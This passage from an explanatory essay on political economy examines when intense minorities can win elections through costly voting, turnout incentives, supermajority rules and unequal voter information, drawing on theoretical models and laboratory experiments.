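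Doubling everyone's cost has no such effect, because it cuts turnout on both sides in the same proportion. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about candidates who choose their positions to get the largest share of the vote. In the classic model, where everyone votes, these candidates converge on the position of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Costly voting can move them away from that position, partly because of the shape of the cost distribution, but the level of turnout plays no role. We therefore can't tell from low turnout whether the intense minority has an advantage.

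### When one side finds voting easier

Krishna and Morgan also assume that voting costs are unrelated to a voter's stakes or side. Suppose instead that costs are evenly spread near zero within each group, but that these low costs are twice as common in the minority, perhaps because its members work next door to the polling station. The minority's total stakes then count double. In the electorate above, its weight rises from 0.5 to 1.0, which exceeds the majority's 0.9, so the result is again domination.

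Conversely, if a group's members have a great deal to lose but work long shifts or live far from a polling station, their stakes can count for less than they should, and the group may lose an election it deserves to win on the total-stakes test. A group's turnout will also understate its stakes if its most affected members find voting hardest.

Organisations and officials can change how much time and effort voting takes. A union that drives its members to the polls makes voting easier for them without changing what they stand to gain. The date officials choose for a local election may also affect the effort of voting more for one group than for another.

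### When nobody votes for free

Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada argue that voting costs can't fall to zero, since even an online voter spends time on registration and security credentials. If everyone's cost is at least some positive amount, the result changes again.

Suppose that voting costs everyone exactly $1, that 900,000 people prefer A and 100,000 prefer B, and that each has $100 at stake. A person is willing to vote only if the chance of being pivotal is at least 1 in 100. Because this threshold is the same on both sides, both must expect the same number of votes. When each side expects x votes, the chance of being pivotal is about 1/√(4πx), which falls to 1 in 100 at about 800 votes. So about 1,600 people vote, and the minority wins half the time, even though its total stakes are a ninth of the majority's.

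This coin toss is a standard finding. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, describe a major strand of research in which each option is equally likely to win, however the population is split, and the number of voters stays below a fixed limit no matter how large the electorate is. In the example, about 1,600 people would still vote if the electorate were 100 million.

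A small difference in stakes can then decide the election. If each member of the minority has $110 at stake and each member of the majority has $100, minority members will vote even when their chance of being pivotal is slightly smaller. Their chance is smaller only if their side is ahead. Solving for turnout gives about 124 minority votes to 103 majority votes, and the minority wins more than nine times in ten, even though it has $11 million at stake in total and the majority has $90 million. The size of each group makes no difference as long as it is large enough to supply these voters.

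More generally, the people who vote in a very large election are those with the most at stake relative to the burden of voting. Taylor and Yildirim find that, as the electorate grows without limit, the people in each group who find voting least burdensome alone determine the outcome. Meir and Ghalme (2025) show in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* that, in the standard model, only people for whom voting is no burden at all keep voting. They also consider voters who use a rule of thumb to estimate their chance of deciding the election. If that estimate shrinks slowly enough as the population grows, there can be several stable equilibria with nearly tied elections.

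Campbell's *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (1999) analyzed decisive minorities well before Krishna and Morgan, using a Poisson model, which treats the exact number of voters as random. The fixed-cost example shows how a decisive minority can exist without contradicting Krishna and Morgan's theorem. A few hundred people decide the election in Krishna and Morgan's model too, but when voting costs are evenly spread near zero, each side's supply of people willing to vote is proportional to its total stakes. When everyone has the same positive cost, that supply no longer limits turnout, so the number of people on each side no longer matters.

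People who vote out of habit or duty can keep the election from becoming a coin toss. *No Midcost Democracy* adds them to a model in which everyone has the same stake in the result and the same positive cost of voting. Suppose 60% of a million people prefer A, everyone has $100 at stake, and a tenth of each side always votes. A then starts 20,000 votes ahead. If voting costs more than about 12 cents, B's other supporters have no reason to try to close the gap, and A wins. If it costs less than about 4 cents, nearly everyone wants to vote, and A wins because B has fewer supporters. Between those costs, the model can have an equilibrium in which just enough of B's supporters turn out to make the election a coin toss. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that election designers should avoid intermediate costs, even if that means choosing a higher cost.

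### When the size of the majority is uncertain

Everyone in the basic model knows what share of the population prefers A. Real voters have to guess, and their own preferences affect their guesses, because someone who prefers A has some reason to think A is popular.

Krishna and Morgan add this uncertainty to a model with a large Poisson electorate and evenly spread voting costs. They find that the side with larger total stakes, calculated from each side's expected share of the population, has the advantage in votes. Its probability of winning approaches one as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. But when the true shares differ from the expected ones, the side with smaller actual total stakes may win.

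Suppose people expect 90% of the population to prefer A, and A's supporters each have a stake of 1 while B's each have a stake of 5. Krishna and Morgan's equations imply that B's supporters turn out at about 6.7 times the rate of A's, partly because they have more at stake and partly because they think a close result more likely. If 90% do prefer A, A still wins. If only 85% do, B gets about 101 votes (15 × 6.7) for every 85 that A gets, and wins even though A has more supporters and they have more at stake in total (85 to 75). This happens because A's supporters expected more people to share their preference than actually did.

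In this example, domination occurs when the true share is between about 83% and 87%. This range disappears if people can predict the split accurately, so good opinion polls would help the side with the larger total stake win. The polls would have to measure the whole population, because a forecast of the vote already includes the effect of turnout.

In their 2015 version, Krishna and Morgan also allow the size of the electorate to vary widely. They give conditions on the distributions of stakes, costs and electorate sizes under which the side with the larger total stake wins a large election with probability one, and show that other outcomes are possible when those conditions fail.

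### Should everyone have to vote?

If Krishna and Morgan's conditions hold, the result of a compulsory election doesn't reflect how much voters have at stake. The minority with $120 each at stake wins a voluntary election but loses a compulsory one, and society forgoes $3 million in the million-person example. Everyone also has to bear the cost of voting, which averages $5 when costs are spread evenly from zero to $10, adding another $5 million.

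The comparison changes if the election would be a coin toss under voluntary voting. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, find that raising turnout is almost always efficient in a sufficiently large electorate. In small elections it is inefficient only if the electorate is evenly divided or almost everyone already votes. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada group this paper with the research that predicts a coin toss. Compared with a coin toss, higher turnout helps the majority win, which is also the better outcome by the total-stakes test when stakes are similar on both sides.

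The case for compulsory voting therefore depends on which failure is more likely. Compulsory voting does harm when a minority has more at stake in total than the majority and some people on both sides can vote with almost no trouble. When few people can vote that easily, or most of those who can belong to one group, it can prevent domination. In the k = 2 example, compulsory voting raises the majority's share of the vote from 38% to 90%.

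A random sample could achieve the same result at lower cost. Under the procedure that Gersbach and colleagues call assessment voting, a randomly chosen group votes first and receives a subsidy to cover the cost of voting. Officials publish the result, and then everyone else may vote. If the first group is large enough, its margin will probably be so wide that nobody else thinks it worth voting. The majority then wins with high probability, even though only a small part of the population has voted.

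Gersbach and colleagues give everyone the same stake, so the majority in their model also has the larger total stake. In an election where the minority has more at stake, a first round of this kind would reflect only the number of people on each side and put the minority far behind before most of its members could vote. The procedure would protect the public against domination by giving up the advantage of voluntary turnout.

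### Supermajority rules

Some decisions require a supermajority of votes, such as amending the state constitution in Florida or Illinois. These rules protect the side that favors the status quo, and because voting takes time and effort, that protection is much stronger than the threshold suggests.

Under a two-thirds rule, A needs twice as many votes as B to win. If everyone has to vote, A needs the support of two thirds of the population. When voting is voluntary, the rule also affects who turns out, because each vote for B offsets two votes for A.

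Suppose A needs more than two-thirds of the vote to win, and the other votes are 19 for A and 9 for B. A is winning, since 19 is more than twice 9, but one more vote for B makes it 19 to 10, and A loses. That vote raises B's chance of winning from zero to one, while making or breaking a tie changes a side's chance by only half. A single vote for A can't fully reverse the result under this rule. When the result is likely to be close to the threshold, a vote for B is therefore about twice as likely to be pivotal as a vote for A, counting ties at half.

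So A faces two obstacles. It needs twice as many votes, and its supporters have half as much reason to cast them. To win, its total stakes must be more than four times B's. Krishna and Morgan prove the general result for large Poisson electorates. If A needs a votes for every b votes against it, A wins when

λv_A > (a/b)² · (1 − λ)v_B,

and B wins when the inequality goes the other way. Simple majority rule, with a = b, is the only one of these rules that gives both sides' stakes equal weight.

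If everyone has the same stake, the inequality also gives the share of the population that must support a change for it to pass.

| Votes needed for a change | Weight on the defenders' stakes | Support needed in the population when stakes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 2.25 | 69% |
| Two thirds | 4 | 80% |
| Three quarters | 9 | 90% |

Suppose the 90% of people in the earlier example, with $10 at stake each, want to repeal a subsidy that the other 10% receive. Under simple majority rule, the recipients keep the subsidy only if they would each lose more than $90 from repeal. Under a two-thirds rule, $22.50 each is enough. Recipients who would lose $50 each therefore keep the subsidy under the two-thirds rule, although repeal would gain the majority $9 for every $5 the recipients lost. If voting were compulsory, the 90% would easily exceed two thirds and repeal the subsidy.

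The defenders' advantage is even greater when few people find it easy to vote. When k is 2, the two-thirds rule multiplies the defenders' squared stakes by eight, because defenders are more likely to be pivotal and turnout rises with the square of that likelihood. Recipients who stood to lose a little more than $10.60 each could then keep the subsidy against nine times as many people who would each gain $10 from its repeal.

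## Do real voters turn out as the theory predicts?

Well over 100 million people voted in the 2008 American presidential election, although the average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The costly voting model implies turnout near zero in an electorate that large. Political scientists call this mismatch the paradox of not voting, or Downs's paradox.

The paradox matters here because intense minorities have influence in the model only through their stakes multiplied by their chance of being pivotal. When that chance is negligible, neither a $120 stake nor a $10 stake is a reason to vote, and people may vote for reasons unrelated to their stakes. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, point out that prominent theories let the chance of being pivotal determine turnout, and so election results, despite this paradox. But the model could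 be wrong about how many people vote and still be right about which side votes at a higher rate. Experimenters can test this by paying people according to who wins and charging them to vote.

### Student elections with money at stake

Levine and Palfrey ran elections with UCLA students for *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (2007). In each election, they randomly divided the students into a larger and a smaller party. The prize for winning was the same for everyone, but each student had a private voting cost between zero and 55% of the prize. Students could vote for their own party or abstain, and they saw the vote totals afterwards. Merlo and Palfrey's *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery* (2013) reports the turnout in 1,500 of these elections.

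| Minority and majority members | Elections | Minority turnout | Majority turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 450 | 44% | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 450 | 48% | 45% |
| 9 and 18 | 200 | 38% | 28% |
| 13 and 14 | 200 | 39% | 36% |
| 17 and 34 | 100 | 33% | 27% |
| 25 and 26 | 100 | 39% | 36% |

The minority voted at a higher rate than the majority every time, which is called the underdog effect. Turnout was higher in close elections than in lopsided ones of the same size. It mostly fell as the electorate grew, though not between the close elections with 27 voters and those with 51.

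The underdog effect was about as strong as the theory predicts. In the lopsided elections with 27 and 51 voters, the majority had 67% of the members but got only about 60% and 62% of the votes. Krishna and Morgan's approximation for large elections gives 61%. In later laboratory studies, Kuo and Wang (2013) replicated the underdog effect and the effect of closeness in the nine-voter version (*The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*), and Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) found that the underdog's higher turnout partly made up for its smaller numbers.

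The level of turnout fits the theory less well. Levine and Palfrey's students voted less than predicted in small electorates and more than predicted in large ones. Levine and Palfrey explain this by supposing that people make mistakes, and do so more often when a mistake loses them little. In their version, called logit quantal response equilibrium, the probability of voting rises smoothly as voting becomes more worthwhile, and is one half when the gain from voting equals its cost. Merlo and Palfrey's estimates for the selfish version imply that about a quarter of the students would have voted even if a single vote could never have mattered.

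Mistakes of this kind hurt an intense minority. If a quarter of a 900,000-person majority and a quarter of a 100,000-person minority vote by mistake, the majority starts 200,000 votes ahead. Each member of the minority then has almost no chance of changing the result, however much they have at stake.

### When the minority stays at home

Other experiments have found the reverse of the underdog effect. Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta recruited 1,200 people online for elections with 30 or 300 voters, some close and some one-sided. In the large one-sided elections, the majority turned out at a higher rate than the minority.

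In *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, Morton and Tyran (2012) recruited Danish adults rather than students and ran elections over the internet. In one experiment, two thirds of each electorate belonged to the majority, and voting cost either 1 or 5 kroner (about $0.20 or $1). When everyone had 10 kroner at stake, about half of the minority and about a third of the majority abstained. Turnout was similar in electorates of 6, 30 and 300, although a majority member's chance of being pivotal fell from about 42% in the smallest to roughly one in a trillion in the largest.

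These participants had no results to learn from between elections, while the UCLA students saw the count each time. That might explain some of the difference, since Kuo and Wang found that voters respond strongly to past elections in which one vote mattered. If so, the UCLA results are a poor guide to a national electorate, where hardly anyone has seen their vote decide an election.

People may also enjoy voting for a winner. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov and colleagues had subjects predict the result before deciding whether to vote. Turnout rose with the lead subjects expected for their own side, whereas selfish voters should stay home if they expect a landslide in either direction. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024) describes a related pattern in two-tier elections, where each group's result feeds into an overall result. Subjects in the minority within their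 own group voted less than the theory predicts, and the shortfall grew as the minority got smaller. The estimated effect of being in the overall minority was in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because the screen didn't tell subjects they were in that minority.

Suppose voting costs are evenly spread from zero to $10, and each person who votes for the winner gets $1 worth of pleasure from it. This adds ten percentage points to turnout on the side that expects to win and nothing to turnout on the other side. A minority of one in ten will usually expect to lose, in which case the added turnout goes to the majority. But if everyone expects a dairy lobby to win a poorly attended local vote, more of the lobby's supporters turn out and its lead grows.

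### Giving the minority more at stake

These comparisons don't test the main claim about intensity, because both sides have the same amount at stake. Morton and Tyran did vary the stakes, although they designed their experiment to study ethical voting. The same subjects also took part in two elections in which each majority member had 4 kroner at stake and each minority member had 10 or 14.

The table combines the three electorate sizes. The majority was twice as large as the minority, so its total stakes are those of two people for every one in the minority.

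| Stake per person, majority and minority | Total stakes, majority against minority | Majority turnout | Minority turnout | Votes for the minority's option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 kroner | 20 against 10 | 66% | 50% | 26% |
| 4 and 10 kroner | 8 against 10 | 64% | 58% | 33% |
| 4 and 14 kroner | 8 against 14 | 62% | 67% | 40% |

Higher stakes clearly brought more of the minority to the polls. The minority should have won the second and third elections by the total-stakes test, but on average it lost both. Part of its gain in votes came from majority members who voted for the minority's side. If every voter had backed their own side, the minority's share would have risen only from 28% to 35%.

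In the electorate of 300 with stakes of 4 kroner for the majority and 14 for the minority, 63% of the minority and 57% of the majority voted. If voters were selfish, these payoffs would imply a symmetric equilibrium in which about two members of the minority vote and nobody in the majority does. The minority would then win more than nine times in ten. Some majority members had to pay 5 kroner to vote with only 4 kroner at stake, so they couldn't have gained from voting even if they had been certain to decide the election. About a third of them voted anyway.

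The experiment was a hard test for Krishna and Morgan's theorem, which depends on some people being able to vote for free or nearly free, because nobody in it could. The stakes were also worth less than $3. The experiment didn't test domination directly, since the minority never had both a higher stake per person and a smaller total stake. But a minority that lost with a total stake of 14 against 8 would presumably have done worse with 7 against 8.

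The minority's main problem was that most of the majority voted. With majority turnout at 62%, the minority would have lost even if every one of its members had voted for its option and nobody had crossed over. This limit applies to any election, whatever makes people vote. If a minority is a share m of the electorate, it can win by turnout alone only if the majority's turnout is below

m / (1 − m).

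Even if they all vote, the 100 farmers, who are 10% of the electorate, can outvote the 900 milk drinkers only if turnout among the drinkers is below about 11%. If 60% of the majority votes, a minority must be at least 37.5% of the electorate to win, even with full turnout.

### Duty and self-expression

The oldest answer to the paradox is that people get something from voting besides a chance to change the result. Riker and Ordeshook (1968) added a term for this, written d here, so that a person votes if

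v · Pr(Piv) + d > c.

If d is a sense of civic duty, it may have little to do with v. Suppose duty is worth $5 to everyone and voting costs are evenly spread from zero to $10. Then half of each side votes, and a majority of 900,000 beats a minority of 100,000 by 450,000 votes to 50,000. The election is in effect a head count, which prevents special-interest domination but also means that minorities lose even when they deserve to win.

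Morton and Tyran found some evidence that people vote out of duty. Many of their participants had earlier played a game in which they could take up to 75 kroner from a stranger. Those who took all of it abstained 47% of the time in the later elections, compared with 35% for everyone else. Most participants still voted for whichever option paid them more, so a sense of duty seems to have raised turnout without changing how people voted.

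People may also vote because they enjoy expressing a preference, and those who care more may enjoy it more. Suppose nobody feels a duty to vote, but voting gives each person pleasure worth 5% of their stake. If each member of the majority has $10 at stake, 5% of them vote, which is 45,000 people. If each member of the minority has $120 at stake, 60% of them vote, which is 60,000 people, and the minority wins. If they have only $50 each at stake, 25,000 of them vote and the minority loses. In both cases the winner is the side that should win under the total-stakes test, even though nobody has to estimate the chance of being pivotal.

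If everyone also feels $5 of duty to vote, the minority loses. The majority's turnout rises to 55%, or 495,000 votes, while the minority can cast at most 100,000, even with $120 each at stake. An intense minority's chances therefore depend on how much of d rises with the stake, which can't be determined from turnout figures alone.

### Voting for the good of one's side

Concern for others can also bring people to the polls. Evren's *Altruism and Voting* presents a model in which altruism produces substantial turnout however large the electorate, without relying on civic duty or cooperation. In ethical voting models, such as Feddersen and Sandroni's, people instead follow the rule for turning out that would be best if everyone who shared their view followed it.

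Much depends on whom voters care about. Suppose they care only about their own side, which has N members with a stake of v each. An altruist then counts the whole side's gain, N · v, rather than v. If voting costs are evenly spread, the share of the side that votes is proportional to N · v · Pr(Piv), and its number of votes, x, is proportional to N² · v · Pr(Piv). Suppose also that turnout is uncertain enough for each side's chance of winning to depend on the ratio of votes. The influence of one more vote is then inversely proportional to x, so

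x ∝ N² · v · (1/x), and therefore x ∝ N · √v.

An ethical rule chosen for the good of the side leads to the same result, because people following it also vote until one more person's burden from voting equals the side's expected gain from that vote.

In this model, a group's votes are proportional to its size but only to the square root of each member's stake. The 900,000 people with $10 each at stake get 72% of the votes against 100,000 people with $120 each, although the minority has more at stake in total. Members of the minority would need $810 each at stake to tie, whereas under the total-stakes test they would need only $90. Loyalty to one's own side therefore protects large groups against domination but makes it much harder for a deserving minority to win.

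Merlo and Palfrey tested these motives on the UCLA data. They treated the highest voting cost, which was actually 0.55 of the prize, as unknown and used each model to estimate it from the students' turnout. The selfish model gave 0.57 and the altruistic model 0.59. The expressive model gave 0.84, with a wide margin of error, and the ethical model gave 5.9, nearly eleven times the true figure. The ethical model predicts such high turnout that only very high costs could explain why so many students abstained. The estimated weight that students put on their group's payoff was close to zero.

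Results differ outside the laboratory. Merlo and Palfrey summarise work by Coate, Conlin and Moro on local liquor referenda in Texas, where the selfish model predicted turnout quite well but overstated how close the results would be. An ethical model reproduced most features of the data. The Texas evidence seems the better guide to real campaigns, because residents arguing over liquor sales in their own town probably feel more loyalty to their side than students assigned to a party by a computer. The wider margins in Texas also suggest that an underdog's extra turnout offsets less of its disadvantage in practice than the selfish model implies.

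### Voting against one's own interest

Some voters may care about everyone, not only their own side, and in a large election they can vote that way at almost no expense to themselves. Suppose a milk drinker would lose $10 from a price support that the farmers deserve on the total-stakes test, but would get 5 cents' worth of satisfaction from voting for the fairer option. If the milk drinker's vote has less than a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the result, the satisfaction outweighs the expected loss. A farmer with $50 at stake and the same conscience would vote against an undeserved price support if the chance were below 1 in 1,000.

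Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni argued that the resulting advantage for the ethical option, which they called moral bias, grows with the size of the electorate. In their experiment, as Morton and Tyran describe it, subjects chose between a selfish option and an ethical one that paid most voters more and reduced inequality. The experimenters then picked one active voter at random to decide the outcome, so adding active voters made each choice less likely to count. About as many subjects chose the ethical option as the selfish one, and subjects chose the ethical option more often when their choice was less likely to count.

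Morton and Tyran found a weaker version of this. When the minority had 14 kroner at stake against the majority's 4, about 10% of the majority voted for the minority's option, compared with 3% when the stakes were equal. But the share of the majority who did so did not grow significantly with the size of the electorate. About 11% of the minority also voted for the majority's option, which the experimenters attributed partly to the appeal of a front-runner and partly to error.

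If moral bias were strong, it would remedy domination, because a concentrated interest with the smaller total stakes would lose support even among its own members. But it works only if voters know how the decision affects other people. The Danish participants could read everyone's payoffs on the screen, whereas few milk drinkers know what a price support is worth to a farmer.

### When some people always vote

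Dutiful voters also affect how easy voting should be, a question Gersbach and colleagues examine in *No Midcost Democracy*. Everyone in their model has the same stake, so it is about how majorities can fail without an intense minority.

In the earlier example, 60% of a million people prefer A, everyone has $100 at stake and a tenth of each side always votes. When voting costs between about 4 and 12 cents, each option can have an even chance of winning. Suppose it costs 8 cents. People are then indifferent about voting when their chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,250, which happens when each side is expected to get about 124,000 votes. A has 60,000 certain votes and B has 40,000, so about 12% of A's other supporters and 23% of B's turn out. Nobody then has a reason to change their decision about whether to vote.

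The same 8-cent cost also allows an equilibrium in which A wins. If people expect only the dutiful to vote, they expect a result of 60,000 to 40,000. One more vote would almost certainly not change the winner, so everyone else stays at home and the expectation comes true. Gersbach and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which A wins exists at every level of cost. At intermediate costs the majority may lose, but the model doesn't show how likely that is.

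However burdensome voting is, the election cannot be a coin toss if the A supporters who vote out of duty outnumber all of B's supporters. When A has 60% support, this requires more than two thirds of people to vote out of duty. When A has 90% support, just over one ninth is enough, so a small share of dutiful voters protects a very large majority.

The range of 4 to 12 cents rises in proportion to the stakes. If each of the million people had $10,000 at stake, it would run from about $4.50 to $11.50, a plausible value for an hour spent voting. The range is also inversely proportional to the square root of the electorate's size, so in a country of 100 million the same stakes would give a range of only about 45 cents to $1.15.

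The advice from Gersbach and colleagues to avoid intermediate voting costs, even by making voting more costly, holds only if dutiful voters split between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else. Suppose a tenth of A's supporters always vote but a fifth of B's do, perhaps because B's supporters belong to an organisation that expects it. B then has 80,000 certain votes to A's 60,000, and raising the cost until nobody else votes would ensure that the minority wins.

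## What happens when voters must spend effort to be informed?

High turnout protects the diffuse majority only if its members know which way to vote. People who vote out of duty can fulfill it without knowing how a bill would affect the price of milk. Finding out might take an evening, and the expected reward is tiny, as it is for voting, because one vote is very unlikely to change the outcome.

Suppose a person would otherwise guess, and so would back the wrong option half the time. Perfect information helps them only if the other votes are tied and their guess would have been wrong, so it is worth

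½ · v · Pr(tie).

If the chance of a tie is 1 in 1,000, the expected value of a vote is half a cent for a person with $10 at stake. Economists call it rational ignorance when people stay uninformed because one vote is so unlikely to matter that learning isn't worth the effort.

A person with $8 million at stake would value the same information at $4,000, and a dairy farmer probably follows milk prices anyway to run the farm. So some people know far more than others. *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics* (Heese 2020) starts from this pattern. Political scientists call it the issue publics hypothesis, which holds that people who care more about an issue learn more about it.

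To see what uneven knowledge does to an election, let x measure how much someone knows. They pick the option that is better for them with probability ½ + x, so x is zero for a guess and ½ for certainty. If all 900 milk drinkers and all 100 farmers vote, the drinkers' expected lead is

2 · (900 · x_drinkers − 100 · x_farmers).

Even if the farmers always vote for the option that serves them, the drinkers win as long as more than about 55.6% of their votes go to the option that serves drinkers. That would happen if just over 11% of the drinkers knew which option that was and the rest tossed coins. The drinkers needed the same 11% when the problem was turnout, because a random guess helps their side no more than an abstention does. This holds only if the guesses don't lean one way.

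### When voters don't know which option helps them

If everyone can see that a price support makes milk more expensive, milk drinkers will vote it down without studying anything. Heese therefore assumes that people know how much they have at stake but not which of two policies would help them. For example, a trade reform may open new markets to some firms and threaten others, and workers may not know how it will affect their own employer. Similarly, suppose a long, technical pricing bill is, as far as voters can tell, equally likely to raise or lower the price of milk. Farmers and drinkers want opposite results, but neither group knows whether to vote for the bill.

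In a simple version of the model, Heese lets voters learn exactly what a bill would do by spending a fixed amount of effort. If learning takes no effort, everyone does it and the majority wins. If it takes too much, nobody does, and the result has nothing to do with what the bill would do. In between, the effort may be worthwhile for a farmer with $50 at stake but not for a drinker with $10. If 901 drinkers vote by coin toss and 100 farmers all vote in their own interest, the farmers' side gets about 550 of the 1,001 votes and wins more than 99% of the time.

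In Heese's example, the minority has the larger total stake, but the argument requires only a larger stake per person. Here the farmers win with $5,000 at stake against about $9,000, so the minority dominates even though everyone votes. This happens only when the cost of becoming informed is tiny, from about 0.05 to 0.3 cents, because a tie is very unlikely when one side expects to win by 100 votes.

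### How the cost of information weights stakes

People can usually learn a little without learning everything, so in the main model each voter chooses how much to learn, x. When x is small, the effort required is proportional to x^d. Halving x then cuts the effort to an eighth if d is 3 and to a thirty-second if d is 5, so rough information takes less effort when d is higher.

Voters keep learning until a little more information would cost as much as it is worth. Its worth is proportional to v · Pr(Piv), and its cost is proportional to x^(d−1), so

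x ∝ [v · Pr(Piv)]^(1/(d−1)).

Stakes also affect how many people bother to learn at all. Most voters already lean towards one option. A drinker who would save $12 if the bill lowered prices and lose $8 if it raised them will vote for the bill unless there is good evidence against it. A report that is right 51% of the time wouldn't change that vote, so it is worth nothing to this person. Weak information is useful only to people who are close to indifferent, and the share of a group who are close enough is itself proportional to x. A group of N members therefore acquires total information proportional to N · x². Substituting for x gives

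power of a group ∝ N · v^(2/(d−1)).

If stakes vary within a group, the last term becomes an average over its members. The formula also assumes that the two groups have the same spread of leanings and that leanings are unrelated to the size of people's stakes. Heese proves that when d is above 3, a large election has an equilibrium in which the more powerful group gets its preferred policy, whatever the bill turns out to do.

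The table shows what this means for a minority of 10% facing a majority whose members have $10 each at stake.

| d | Weight on a stake of v | Stake each minority member needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 3 | Almost v | About $90 |
| 4 | v^(2/3) | $270 |
| 5 | v^(1/2) | $810 |
| 9 | v^(1/4) | About $66,000 |

When d is just above 3, people's influence is nearly proportional to their stakes, and the result passes the total-stakes test. As d rises, everyone becomes a little informed and the election approaches a head count. A minority with $120 each at stake deserves to win but does so only if d is below about 3.3, and the farmers with $50 each never win.

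If d were below 3, stakes would count more than proportionally, much as they did when few people found voting easy, but the equilibrium would disappear in a large electorate. The stronger group's lead, as a share of the vote, is proportional to Pr(Piv)^(2/(d−1)). In a close election with n voters, both Pr(Piv) and the random variation in the vote share shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The lead shrinks more slowly than the random variation only if the exponent is less than 1, which requires d to be more than 3. Information can therefore decide a large election only when stakes don't count more than proportionally.

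Domination is still possible if a few members of the majority hold most of its stake, because the formula shrinks large stakes the most. Suppose d is 5, and 90 of the 900 drinkers have $100 each at stake while the rest have almost nothing. The drinkers would lose to 100 farmers with $85 each at stake, even though the drinkers have $9,000 at stake in total and the farmers have $8,500.

### When one side learns more easily

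*Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (Heese, 2022) describes this equilibrium as a tug-of-war. In the model, voting is compulsory and free, and voters are again unsure which policy benefits them. The group whose members together have more precise information wins, even if it is smaller.

One example in the paper has 31 voters, with the majority expected to be twice the size of the minority. Nobody leans either way, so everyone has a reason to learn something. When d is 2 and everyone has the same stake, the majority wins 65% of the time. When each member of the minority has four times as much at stake, that falls to 21%. If d is 3, so that rough information takes less effort to get, the majority still wins 75% of the time against the same minority.

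Precision depends on how easily people learn as well as on their stakes. In the 2020 model, someone who needs twice as much effort to learn the same amount behaves exactly like someone with half as much at stake. If d is just above 3 and farmers need half as much effort as drinkers, the farmers' $5,000 counts as $10,000 and beats the drinkers' $9,000. If d is 5, the farmers win only if they need about one-sixteenth as much effort as the drinkers. An association that reads the bill and sends its members a one-line summary could easily save them that much effort.

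The same mechanism can defeat a group that deserves to win. Heese gives the example of older people, who may have the most at stake in a health reform but find it harder to look things up online.

A third party can also make one side less informed. Heese calculates that if it replaces useful information with empty messages for a share of the drinkers, who know this may happen to them, the drinkers' power falls by the same share. With d just above 3, sending empty messages to 45% of the drinkers would be enough for the farmers to win. A group also loses power if its members start with widely different beliefs, because fewer of them are close enough to indifference to learn anything.

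### When nobody bothers to learn

The tug-of-war is only one of the possible equilibria. It requires a close election, because otherwise nobody has a reason to become informed. Since almost everyone in a large electorate is uninformed, the election can be close only if the uninformed votes split almost evenly.

In Heese's explanation, voters consider what they could infer from a tie. If the election is closer when the bill lowers prices than when it raises them, a tie suggests that the bill lowers prices. A voter whose ballot matters only in a tie should take this into account, and in equilibrium the uninformed adjust their beliefs until they split nearly evenly. This is demanding reasoning for people who won't make the effort to read about the bill. The Danish experiment gives some reason to doubt that voters reason this way, since turnout there hardly responded to the chance of deciding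 the election.

In another equilibrium, people vote on what they already believe. Suppose 60% of the electorate favours the pricing bill because most drinkers expect it to lower prices. The likely margin is so wide that nobody gains by checking, and the bill passes. If it raises prices, the farmers win even though they have less at stake in total and know no more than the drinkers. If first impressions are correct, the drinkers win just as easily. A group that can influence first impressions, perhaps by choosing the bill's name, may not need its members to be better informed.

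There is also an intermediate equilibrium, in which voters learn something but the same option wins whatever the bill would do. The winner depends on voters' initial beliefs and the groups' relative power. The theory doesn't determine which of the three equilibria a real electorate would reach.

### Politicians who know who is watching

Most policies never come to a direct vote, and politicians usually know more about them than voters do. The lecture slides *Political Economics* (Ponzetto, 2010) present a standard model of party competition in which voters matter in proportion to how likely they are to be informed.

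Suppose a price support gives each of 100 farmers $50 and costs each of 900 drinkers $10. If everyone knows about it, a politician who backs it gains $5,000 worth of goodwill from farmers and loses $9,000 worth from drinkers, so the politician should oppose it. But if 90% of farmers and 5% of drinkers know, the gain is $4,500 and the loss is $450. With the same share of farmers informed, the politician would gain by backing it until half the drinkers knew.

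In this setting, unequal attention can make policy favor high-stakes voters more than the total-stakes test would. When everyone is informed, voters already respond in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. If people with higher stakes are also more likely to be informed, their stakes count twice. If the chance of being informed rose in proportion to the stake, each person's weight would depend on the stake squared, and the farmers would win by 250,000 to 90,000. Heese notes a similar contrast with work by Filip Matějka and Guido Tabellini, in which candidates cater to attentive voters and attention moves policy away from the best outcome. Heese's own model starts from a head count, so giving stakes extra weight improves the result.

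Lohmann (1998), in *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests*, explains why small groups watch politicians more closely. Voters can't observe everything an incumbent does, so incumbents improve their chances of re-election by favouring groups that are better able to monitor them. Monitoring takes effort and benefits the whole group, so it has the free-rider problem that Olson described. Ten companies can split the salary of someone who follows every committee hearing, but 340 million people are unlikely to organise to hire one. Policy therefore favours the small group, even when the majority loses more than the group gains.

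Lohmann doesn't conclude that unequal monitoring leaves voters as a whole worse off, because scrutiny also makes good incumbents more likely to survive than poor ones. That benefits everyone, including people who never watched. A milk drinker might lose $10 to the price support and still gain from having a more capable legislator. The price support would still be domination, but the overall effect of unequal monitoring is ambiguous.

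### Campaign money and uninformed voters

Organised groups can also pay politicians to adopt policies that lose them informed votes. In *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, a 1994 working paper published as an article in 1996, Grossman and Helpman model two parties that want as many seats as possible. The parties have fixed positions on ideological issues such as abortion, but choose their positions on other policies. Informed voters compare the parties on all their positions. A share α of voters can't evaluate the other policies, and campaign spending sways some of these voters. Interest groups tell each party how much they will give for each position it might take.

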